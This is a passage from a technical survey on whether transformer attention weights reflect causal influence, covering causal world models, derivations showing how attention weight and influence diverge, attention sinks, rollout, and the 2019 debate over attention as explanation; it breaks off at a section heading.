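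Spriteworld allows a better check because its simulator provides the true mask. Across all thresholds, the transformer's map separated interacting from non-interacting pairs almost perfectly. But agents that used the true mask always learned best, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledge a "sizable gap" between the true mask and the learned one.

### Separating direct from indirect effects

Rohekar and colleagues also look for causal structure in attention, but they object to treating high weights as direct evidence of influence. In their view a high weight shows only that two tokens are associated, and the association may run through a third token or come from a hidden common cause.

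They start from a linear structural equation model, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise of its own. With the direct effects in a matrix $G$ and the strengths of the noise in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$,

$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = (I - G)^{-1} \Lambda U .$$

The inverse $(I - G)^{-1}$ equals $I + G + G^2 + \dots$, where $G^k$ contains the effects along paths of $k$ arrows. An attention layer has a similar form, $Z = MV$, where $M$ is the attention map, $V$ the values and $Z$ the outputs. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat $M$ as the counterpart of $(I - G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and the values as the counterpart of the noise. On this interpretation, an attention weight measures a total effect along all paths.

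Suppose A affects B with strength 0.5, B affects C with strength 0.5, and A has no direct effect on C. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - G)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

A threshold of 0.05 would turn the 0.25 in the corner into an arrow from A to C. To avoid this mistake, Rohekar and colleagues compute the covariances of the outputs as $MM^\top$ and test whether two tokens are still correlated after accounting for other tokens. With noise of variance 1, the covariance of A and C is 0.25. B accounts for all of it, since $0.5 \times 0.625 / 1.25 = 0.25$, so the test gives no arrow between A and C.

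A standard algorithm for causal discovery runs many such tests and combines the results. It usually can't return a single graph, because the chain from A through B to C implies the same independences as the reverse chain. Instead, it returns a family of graphs that fit the tests equally well, with marks showing where an arrow's direction is unknown or a hidden common cause is possible.

By their theorem, this family contains the true graph if a causal model generated each sequence, the network has learned to represent every token uniquely, and the independences in the data match those in the graph. The derivation also assumes that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, but that theorem concerns the shape of a sum's distribution, not whether two tokens' values are correlated. For example,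 two balls that roll side by side would probably have very similar values.

They tested the method on a language model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, looking for the smallest set of words that accounts for each classification. For reviews of 60 tokens, the method needed 3.5 words on average, while a search guided by the raw attention weights needed 13.1. In one negative review, the searches based on raw weights picked out "bad" but also "pizza" or "cinema", while the independence tests led to "bad" and "but". These experiments examine what the classifier depends on, and there was no true causal graph to compare the results with.

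Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, extended the approach to GPT models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones. The order of the tokens therefore determines the direction of every arrow. Dividing each row of the attention map by its diagonal entry undoes the softmax's normalization. Each head in the last layer yields a separate graph for each sequence.

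They applied this to Othello and chess, treating each move as a token. In one Othello game, Black's first move flips a disc that makes Black's second move possible, and the recovered graph contains an arrow from the first move to the second. They trained a model on real games and tested it on random sequences of legal moves. The model was more likely to continue with a legal move when the independence tests gave clear results. This links good predictions to clear structure in the attention map, although both might be more common in sequences that resemble the training games.

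### What training does to the weights

Training rewards accurate predictions, and the weights in each row must sum to one, so any weight on an irrelevant ball is unavailable for a relevant one. This gives premise 3 some initial plausibility. Nam and colleagues make a more careful argument for their own model. A hidden object's influence neighborhood is the smallest set of objects that predicts it as well as everything visible does. Objects outside the neighborhood can't reduce the error, so some of the best possible solutions concentrate attention inside it.

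In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove that training finds such solutions in one simplified setting. Their data are sequences of symbols with a hidden graph, in which each position has at most one parent, always an earlier position. The parent's symbol determines the probabilities for the child's symbol. The graph is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities are redrawn for each one. The last symbol is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it.

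Suppose that in a particular sequence the symbol "a" usually leads to "b". The model can detect this only by comparing each position's symbol with its parent's, so it needs the graph. Two attention layers are enough. In the first layer, every position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second, the last position attends to the positions whose copied symbol matches its own, and the model uses the symbols at those positions to make its prediction.

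Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this solution. The gradient for a pair of positions reflects their mutual information, a measure of how much one symbol helps predict the other. If position 1 affects position 2 and position 2 affects position 4, position 4 can't share more information with position 1 than with position 2. The largest gradients therefore correspond to true arrows, and the first layer's attention matrix converges to the adjacency matrix, which has a one for every arrow and a zero elsewhere.

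The transformer in the proof has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks, and each layer appends its output to the token instead of adding it. Appending makes the analysis easier without changing what an attention-only transformer can compute. When positions have several parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a solution that distributes the arrows across several heads, so no single head's attention map contains the whole graph. They find in experiments that trained transformers learn this solution, but they don't prove it.

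The result doesn't directly apply to a billiard table, because the hidden graph depends only on positions in the sequence and never changes, while the arrows between balls change with the state of the table. The proof also assumes that the parents are in the sequence. If positions 2 and 3 had a common parent that was missing from the sequence, they would share information, and the largest gradient could connect two positions that don't affect each other.

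Larger models can also learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested TabPFN on a table with two informative columns among many random ones. Attention was spread over many columns in the middle layers but concentrated on the two informative ones in the last layer.

### From useful inputs to causes

Premise 4 has a respectable basis in causal theory. Suppose the record contains every object that matters and the noise affecting each object is independent of the rest. Then, as Pitis and colleagues note, an object's parents are all that one needs to predict its next state:

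$$p(s'_i \mid s, a) = p(s'_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) .$$

Here $s'_i$ is the object's next state, $s$ and $a$ are the complete present state and action, and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the present values of the object's parents. In general, a variable's effects can also help predict it, as a wet street helps predict that it has rained. A world model that predicts the future doesn't have this problem, because its whole input comes before the state it predicts.

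In their paper on GPT, Rohekar and colleagues suggest that if a causal model and a collection of surface statistics predict equally well, the causal model may be more compact and therefore easier for training to find. They don't prove this.

Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, tested premises 3 and 4 together by comparing TabPFN's attention with known causal graphs. They generated 300 random causal models with linear equations and 300 with nonlinear ones, each with 5 to 12 variables, and produced a dataset from each. Each column was a token, and TabPFN predicted the last column, the target. They then checked whether the target's token gave more attention to its direct causes than to other columns. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen direct cause receives more attention than a randomly chosen other column, so 0.5 is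 chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the scores for linear equations, averaged over the six heads of each layer.

| Layer | Predicting a number | Predicting a category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| 2–3 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.44–0.45 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.941 |
| 11 | 0.983 | 0.926 |

Attention in the early layers does not help identify causes, and in layer 1 it is misleading when the target is a number. From layer 5 on, it identifies causes very well. The best single heads reach 0.989 for numeric targets and 0.947 for categorical ones. Attention in the late layers also distinguishes direct causes from indirect ones. By layer 11, direct causes receive an average weight of 0.276, while indirect causes and unrelated columns both average 0.076. The nonlinear equations gave the same pattern.

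The evidence for premise 2 is weaker. Among direct causes, the correlation between attention weight and causal strength never exceeded 0.28. That figure may understate the relationship, because Li and colleagues measured strength as positive or negative, and causes that raise the target received as much attention as causes that lower it.

In the attention between the other columns, by contrast, no single head did much better than chance at finding the arrows. The average score was 0.51 or 0.52 depending on the task, and the best was 0.647. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the weights of all six heads together, which scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The weights therefore contain some information about these arrows, but nobody would see it by looking at an attention map.

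One likely explanation is that TabPFN has to predict only the target, so it never had to learn what causes the other columns. A world model has to predict every object, so the good result for the target is the closer comparison. But the test favored premise 4, because the target was always last in the causal order, so it had no effects that could attract attention, and because every variable had independent noise.

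*TabPFN-Wide* (2025) averages the attention between each column and the target over all samples, heads and layers, and uses the result as a proxy for that column's importance, though it reports that the maps vary a lot. This average includes the early layers, where Li and colleagues found no useful signal.

A model's internal vectors may be a better place than its attention maps to look for what it has learned about causes. In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to reconstruct the causal graph from TabPFN's internal vectors, without using its attention weights. This network outperformed several traditional methods of causal discovery, and it worked best with vectors from layers 4 to 6. The model can therefore contain information about directed causal links between columns that no individual attention head shows.

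### Hiding objects during training

Nam and colleagues make the most developed current case for leaving interactions implicit in an ordinary transformer instead of building an explicit graph. They accept that premise 3 may fail under normal training. A world model can often predict a ball well by continuing its previous motion, so it can reach a low error while neglecting rare collisions. They train their model, Causal-JEPA, on a task that makes this shortcut unavailable.

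A fixed image encoder first converts each video frame into slots. For every training example, Nam and colleagues pick some objects at random and hide their slots throughout the recorded history, except at the earliest time step. In place of each hidden slot, the transformer receives a token that combines the object's earliest state, which identifies it, with a code for the time step. It has to reconstruct the hidden history and predict the future of all objects. The loss is

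$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[\bar z^i_\tau \neq z^i_\tau]\; \lVert \hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau \rVert^2 \right],$$

where $z^i_\tau$ is the true state of object $i$ at time $\tau$, $\bar z^i_\tau$ is what the transformer receives and $\hat z^i_\tau$ is its prediction. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ restricts the sum to hidden states. If the hidden object is ball B, the transformer can no longer extend B's path and has to infer from the other balls where B went. Once training is over, the whole history is visible.

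Their theorem describes the best possible reconstruction of a hidden state:

$$\hat z^{i*}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[z^i_t \mid Z_T^{(-i)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z^i_t \mid \mathcal{N}_t(i)\big] .$$

The first equality holds because the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The second follows from the definition of the influence neighborhood $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$, where $Z_T^{(-i)}$ again stands for everything visible. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model that ignores information in the neighborhood can't reach the lowest possible error. This is slightly too strong, because an object might affect the hidden state's uncertainty but not its mean, and a model could then ignore that object without increasing its error.

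The theorem is about predictions and doesn't mention attention weights. A corollary connects the two by stating that training with many different hidden objects "encourages" attention to match the influence neighborhood. This is based on an argument that some of the best solutions concentrate attention in this way, and an expectation that varying which objects are hidden will favor those solutions.

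The main experiments use CLEVRER, a collection of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual and ask what would have happened if the scene had been different. A second network answers the questions using the trajectories that the world model predicts. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly for each maximum number of slots, out of seven, that Nam and colleagues hid during training.

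| Slots hidden | With the VideoSAUR encoder | With the SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

With VideoSAUR, hiding objects raised the score by 21 points, compared with less than 7 points across all questions. With SAVi, hiding two slots helped most, and hiding four made the model worse than hiding none. SlotFormer, the transformer model described earlier, scored 47.3 with SAVi.

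Hiding whole objects may not be what taught the model about interactions. Nam and colleagues also tried hiding the same proportion of slots at random, regardless of which object they belonged to. At the highest proportion, the model with VideoSAUR scored 68.9 percent on the counterfactual questions with random hiding, and 69.8 percent with contiguous blocks of slots hidden. Both scores are as good as those from hiding whole objects, even though scattered gaps leave parts of an object's own history visible. Nam and colleagues reply that hiding whole objects gives steadier results as the proportion changes.

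Hiding whole objects in training did work best in Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Planning with the model succeeded in 88.7 percent of trials when one object's history was hidden, compared with 76.0 percent when no history was hidden, 84.7 percent when random parts of it were, and 55.3 percent when contiguous blocks of it were. A much larger model that works on image patches did slightly better, at 91.3 percent, but took more than eight times as long to plan.

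These scores don't measure attention, so Nam and colleagues examined it using PHYRE, the physics puzzles mentioned earlier. They followed SPARTAN in treating attention between slots as a proxy for interactions. In their main example, the model trained without hiding spread its attention widely and gave fairly high weights to less relevant slots, while Causal-JEPA focused on the slot involved in the interaction. Causal-JEPA's predicted motions also looked more plausible, and early collisions more often had the right consequences later.

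PHYRE doesn't supply the true interactions at each moment, so these are selected examples that the researchers judged by eye. The researchers also don't use premise 4, because they allow for hidden confounders. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that they haven't validated the method on known causal graphs and leave that test to future work.

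## How attention weight and influence come apart inside a model

Comparing attention weights with known causal graphs would test all four premises at once. Premises 1 and 2 can also be checked by hand, because they concern only the network's arithmetic. Premise 1 is that information passes between tokens only through attention. Premise 2 is that a larger weight means a larger effect from the sending token, which fails even in a single head.

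### Moving a ball slightly

Suppose one head updates ball D from balls A, B and C. It masks out D's own token, so D's state influences the update only through the query $q$, which helps to set the weights. The update is $o = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$. If we move ball $j$ slightly, its token $x_j$ changes by a small amount $dx$, which affects the update in two ways.

The ball's content changes. Its value $v_j = W_V x_j$ shifts by $W_V\,dx$, and the head passes on the share $\alpha_j$ of that shift.

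The ball's key changes too, and with it the score $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, which shifts by $q^\top W_K\,dx/\sqrt{d_k}$. A higher score raises the ball's own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j} = -\alpha_j\alpha_k \quad (k \neq j).$$

Multiplying each of these changes by the corresponding value and adding them up gives $\alpha_j v_j - \alpha_j \sum_k \alpha_k v_k = \alpha_j (v_j - o)$. Adding the two effects gives the derivative that supported premise 2 earlier:

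$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j\left( W_V + \frac{(v_j - o)\,q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}} \right).$$

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives an equivalent formula. If a ball's attention weight is zero, moving it very slightly has no effect. But the expression in parentheses can differ enough between balls that one with a lower weight has more influence than one with a higher weight.

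For example, suppose A, B and C have weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scalar values 2, 1 and 7. The update is 1.40 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 2. Suppose also that shifting a ball by one unit raises its value by 1 and its score by $c$, while other features, such as its speed, make up the rest of the score. The derivative of the update with respect to ball $j$'s position is then $\alpha_j\,(1 + c\,(v_j - 2))$.

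| Ball | Weight | Value | Derivative if c = 0 | If c = 1 | If c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| C | 0.05 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

When position has no effect on the scores, the derivatives equal the weights, which is the best case for premise 2. When $c$ is 1, B receives a quarter of the attention but has no influence, because the effects of the rise in its value and the rise in its weight cancel. When $c$ is 4, the order of influence reverses the order of attention.

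Premise 2 is safer for small weights. Castin and colleagues point out that a transformer's normalization layers keep every token within a range fixed by the network's parameters. This puts an upper limit on the expression in parentheses, so a small enough weight does guarantee a small local effect. But how small the weight must be depends on the trained network, so a threshold such as the 0.05 that Pitis and colleagues used in Spriteworld does not guarantee a small effect in every network.

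The formula covers only the effect of other balls. If the receiver itself moves, its query changes, which shifts every weight. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this effect has no upper limit when the inputs are unrestricted. For example, if three tokens have the states 0, 10 and −10, and each number serves as query, key and value, the token at 0 gives all three a weight of one third. A tiny shift in that token's state changes its update by 67 times the size of the shift. The change in its query contributes 66.7, which is the variance of the three values, and its weight on itself contributes only 0.33. The diagonal of an attention map is therefore a poor measure of how much an object's next state depends on its present one.

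### Removing a ball

Deleting ball $j$ leaves the other scores as they were, but the softmax now divides by a smaller total, so each remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. The new update is $(o - \alpha_j v_j)/(1-\alpha_j)$, and the change is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{o - \alpha_j v_j}{1-\alpha_j} - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j).$$

In the example, deleting ball A leaves the update unchanged, while deleting B raises it by 0.33 and deleting C lowers it by 0.26. A has the least influence, even though it gets 70 percent of the attention, because its value equals the weighted average of all three balls. When A is deleted and the weights of B and C are rescaled to add up to one, the weighted average is still 2.

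If we write $m_j$ for the average content of the remaining balls, the formula becomes $\Delta_j = \alpha_j\,(m_j - v_j)$. Attention would rank removals correctly if every ball's content differed from the average of the rest by the same amount. This condition fails when several balls carry similar content, as cars braking together in a queue might, or when a single unusual ball has a small weight, as a lone cyclist in traffic might.

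Deleting A has no effect, but its derivative is 0.70, so these two measures of influence disagree with each other as well as with the weights. Neither is wrong, because they correspond to two different definitions discussed earlier, the null counterfactual and the non-zero derivative.

An experimenter can also "remove" a ball by setting its value to zero while leaving the attention weights unchanged. The update then changes by $-\alpha_j v_j$, which is −1.40 for A, −0.25 for B and −0.35 for C, so A now has the largest effect. Anyone comparing attention with a removal test therefore needs to know which kind of removal the test used.

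### A weight that is zero only for now

Both calculations describe the present state. Suppose D's head splits its weight between a cushion, with score 0 and value 0, and a distant ball C, with score −10 and value 7. C's weight is 0.000045 and the update is 0.0003. Deleting or nudging C would change almost nothing. But if C were directly in front of D, the network might give it a score of 3. Its weight would then be 0.95 and the update 6.7.

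Rounding can turn a very small attention weight into an exact zero, and some models switch connections off completely. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) does this with a mask that the network computes from the current state, so moving an object can switch its connection back on. Only a mask that blocks the connection in every state rules out an effect through that attention head.

The near-zero weight is correct if we ask what would happen without C, but wrong if we ask whether C could have moved D by being somewhere else, as Halpern's definition allows. An engineer can't use the present attention map to find out what a planner would have done if a car had been one meter closer.

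### Heads that cancel and content that goes unused

A layer with several heads adds their outputs after multiplying each by a matrix of its own:

$$o_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_O^{(h)} v^{(h)}_j .$$

Suppose two heads each give A a weight of 0.9, but one adds A's position to the update and the other subtracts it. The average attention weight on A is 0.9, yet the two contributions cancel and nothing about A's position reaches the receiver. A network can also spread a computation over many heads so that none has a clear attention pattern. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy transformer that has to look up one cell in a memory. Flipping the bit in the correct cell changed the output about 99.5 percent of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5 percent of the time. But for most addresses, the final query barely concentrated its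 attention on the correct cell.

The feed-forward network after each attention step can also make attention weight and influence differ, and for collisions this may be the most important reason they do. To predict whether ball A will hit ball B, a model needs both positions. It can collect A's position at every time step with a constant weight of 0.5 and let the feed-forward network compute a push that is positive when the balls touch and zero otherwise. While the balls are half a meter apart, moving A by a centimeter doesn't change the prediction for B, yet the attention map is the same as at contact. Such a model has learned the physics correctly, but its attention weights only show which ball's position the model uses to predict collisions, not when a collision happens.

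### Tokens that absorb attention

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token has useful information for it. In many trained transformers, the surplus weight goes to a few tokens that carry little content, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. In vision transformers, sinks are typically patches of background. Su and colleagues stress that a token is a sink only if its high attention is out of proportion to its contribution.

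*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the surplus weight does little harm because the first token's value vector is close to zero. Sinks also seem to depend little on the input, since they persist in sequences of random tokens, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026). In the language model Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token stays low in the earliest layers and jumps at around layer 2, along with the length of that token's vector.

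Attention sinks are best documented in language and vision models, but softmax weights over billiard balls must also sum to one. In an object-based model, a background slot, an empty slot or a distant ball could plausibly serve as a sink. Ball C, the distant ball that received a weight of 0.67 in the first example, might be one.

Ignoring a sink is risky because its weight reduces the weight on everything else, even when its value is zero. Suppose a sink has weight 0.90 and value 0, and ball A has weight 0.10 and value 20, so the update is 2. Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. But under the deletion formula, removing the sink raises A's weight to 1 and the update to 20.

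Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the value vectors of sinks point against those of the other tokens. They conclude that sinks actively suppress the content that weak attention to many tokens would otherwise let in. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) likewise finds that a sink's value vector keeps its own orientation and is not simply a vector near zero.

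### Weighting attention by content

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple repair. In place of the weight they use the length of the vector that the sender actually adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O v_j .$$

This norm-weighted attention equals the size of the change in the head's output when the sender's value is set to zero and the weights are held fixed. It handles sinks with short value vectors well. In the language model BERT, the token that separates two passages receives very large weights, but its vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The length of $f(x_j)$ typically varied by about 22 percent around its mean, which is small compared with the differences between attention weights. Most of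 the benefit of weighting by norm in BERT therefore seems to come from special tokens and punctuation.

Length says nothing about direction, so two long vectors can still cancel. Cunningham and Cirone add a third factor, the cosine of the angle between the sender's vector and the layer's output:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big).$$

These contribution weights sum to one over all heads and senders, and are negative for a sender that opposes the output. When Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens in four language models, contribution weights identified the important ones best and raw attention worst, with norm-weighted attention in between. They removed tokens by setting their value vectors to zero, which is the kind of removal the other two measures describe, so the test was harder for raw attention. They also left sinks out of the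 main comparison, because zeroing sinks put the attention-based measures at a particular disadvantage.

Neither repair recovers the deletion effects in the example with A, B and C. Norm-weighted attention gives 1.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and contribution weights give 0.70, 0.125 and 0.175. Both rank C above B but still rank A first, even though deleting A changes nothing. Both also treat the attention weights as fixed, which leaves out the second term of the derivative. As a result, they give C the same score whether $c$ is 0 or 4, while its true local influence rises from 0.05 to 1.05. Contribution weights also become very large when heads nearly cancel, because the output in the denominator is then close to zero.

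### Routes through many layers

Everything so far concerns a single layer, but each further layer mixes the content of different objects. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace content back to the original tokens. They average the heads of each layer $l$ into one map $W^{(l)}$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers:

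$$R = \prod_{l} \left( \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} \right),$$

with the last layer on the left. CoDA's mask and SPARTAN's count of paths are products of the same general form.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking each word, compared with 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, where little information from different words has mixed, the raw weights reached 0.69. In a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment, rollout correlated with the model's gradients only slightly better than raw attention did (0.13 versus 0.09).

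The halves in the formula reflect an assumption that a token keeps half of its old content in every layer and takes the other half from attention. In the earlier example, where A strikes B and B strikes C, the plain product of two maps gave A an influence of 0.21 on C. With the halves, the result is 0.06. If attention supplied a tenth of each new token, the result would be 0.004. The real proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rollout does not use.

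Rollout also can't show one route cancelling another, because all its entries are positive. If A raises C's predicted speed directly and lowers it by the same amount through B, A has no net effect on that prediction, but rollout adds the two routes' weights together and counts the total as A's influence.

Depth causes a problem that is especially serious for anyone who wants to know which object affects which. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure how different the rows of a rollout matrix are with the Dobrushin coefficient,

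$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}| ,$$

which is 0 when all rows are equal. They prove that when $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the same list of numbers. The matrix may still indicate which senders are prominent overall, but it no longer indicates who receives their influence.

This can happen quickly. Suppose balls A and B interact while C rolls alone. In every layer, A and B give each other a weight of 0.35 and give C 0.05. C gives A and B 0.05 each, and each ball gives the rest to itself. The table shows A's influence on B and C as calculated by rollout.

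| Layers | On B | On C | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

After eight layers, the depth of PlanT 2.0, a threshold of 0.05 would already connect A to C. This happens because rollout repeatedly multiplies small positive weights, regardless of what the network does with the content. In the networks that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows did grow more alike with depth. Rollout and a gradient-based method agreed on some of the top variables, but their overall rankings agreed only weakly. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads, but reject it as a causal explanation because it leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward networks. Those omitted parts could also keep the influences on B and C distinct in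 the real network.

Attention weights can also overstate influence. Orujlu and colleagues mention over-squashing, in which a network compresses content from many tokens until its output is no longer sensitive to individual ones. The product of the weights along a route can then be substantial even though almost no information about the original object reaches the end.

*AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with a method that perturbs attention and observes the output. On a set of photographs, a version of rollout adapted to models that generate text had a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for the perturbation method. One disadvantage of rollout is that it doesn't use the output, so it gives the same explanation whatever the model predicts.

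### Slots that already contain other objects

Premise 1 holds for tokens, but whether it holds for objects depends on how the tokens came about. Let $s_A$ be the true state of ball A, $z_k$ the slot that an encoder assigns to object $k$, and $\hat s_B$ the predicted state of B. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \hat s_B}{\partial s_A} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \hat s_B}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial s_A} .$$

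An attention map between slots can at best indicate how much the prediction for B depends on each slot. It doesn't show how much each slot depends on each object. Suppose that B's slot changes by 0.1 when A moves by 1, and that the prediction for B follows B's own slot one for one. A then has an influence of 0.1 on the prediction for B, even if the attention weight on A's slot is zero in every layer, because the information travels inside B's own token along the residual connection. Conversely, attention from B to A's slot may not reflect A's influence, since B may be retrieving information about itself that ended up in A's slot.

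Leaks of this kind are easy to introduce. The standard description of a robot block-pushing task includes the block's position relative to the gripper. If the block's token contains this relative position, the token changes whenever the gripper moves, even when the block stays still. Pitis and colleagues dropped the relative positions for this reason. In Pong, they gave each object's token only that object's features and set the rest to zero. With images, nobody can simply delete the leaked information, because the image network that precedes the slots may blend neighboring objects into the same feature, especially where two balls touch, which is also where they interact.

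In their simulated environments, Lei and colleagues kept information about different objects from mixing by giving the encoder the true outline of every object and encoding each one separately. They list the need for already separated objects as a limitation. SlotFormer and Causal-JEPA learn from slots without such outlines, so one object's slot may contain traces of another. This makes their attention maps harder to interpret, even after correcting for norms and layers. Testing whether such a model's prediction for object B depends on ball A requires changing the ball in the picture and encoding the scene again, because deleting A's slot leaves any trace of A in B's slot.

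## Tests of attention as an explanation in language and formal tasks

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with recurrent networks, which mix information from different words, much as an image encoder can mix information from two touching balls. In 2019, several researchers tested attention in text classifiers of a kind that is now outdated. A recurrent network did most of the processing, one or two attention layers sat on top of it, and the output was usually a single label for the whole text. People who interpret the attention maps of transformers still face the same objections.

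### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model, a BiLSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces for each word a vector that also contains information about the surrounding words. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

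They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used the change in the output when they deleted a word and reran the model. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half, as expected by chance.

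The table shows the average agreement with attention. For the first three tasks, it covers only texts that the model assigned to one of the two classes, but results for the other class were similar.

| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Deletion, BiLSTM | Gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short movie-review excerpts | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
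| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column gives results for a simpler network that replaces the BiLSTM and processes each word separately. Agreement is much higher there, so much of the disagreement probably comes from mixing words before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was higher than the agreement of either with attention.

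Next, they froze the trained BiLSTM and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 in both cases. Such alternatives existed for a large number of texts. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in those records are enough to determine the classification.

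When the output is a single number, it is easy to find different attention weights that produce the same output. Suppose three words contribute scores of −2, −4 and −6. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of −4, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, although the two sets put weight on entirely different words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by an easier standard, asking only whether the weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of what the recurrent network had done before. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, which is the same as deleting a ball from a single head.

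Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. But in the recurrent models that assign attention weights to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight left the label unchanged for 86 to 91 percent of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant (the overdetermination problem), since any of several sentences may be enough to identify a question about sports.

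They therefore removed items one after another until the label changed. If attention weights rank importance well, removing the items with the highest weights first should change the label after few removals. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes neighboring items, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer on more than half of all texts.

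Without such an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for separate words. Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention, the kind of attention transformers use, in which every token receives its own update. They warn that it might behave differently.

### An explanation or the only one

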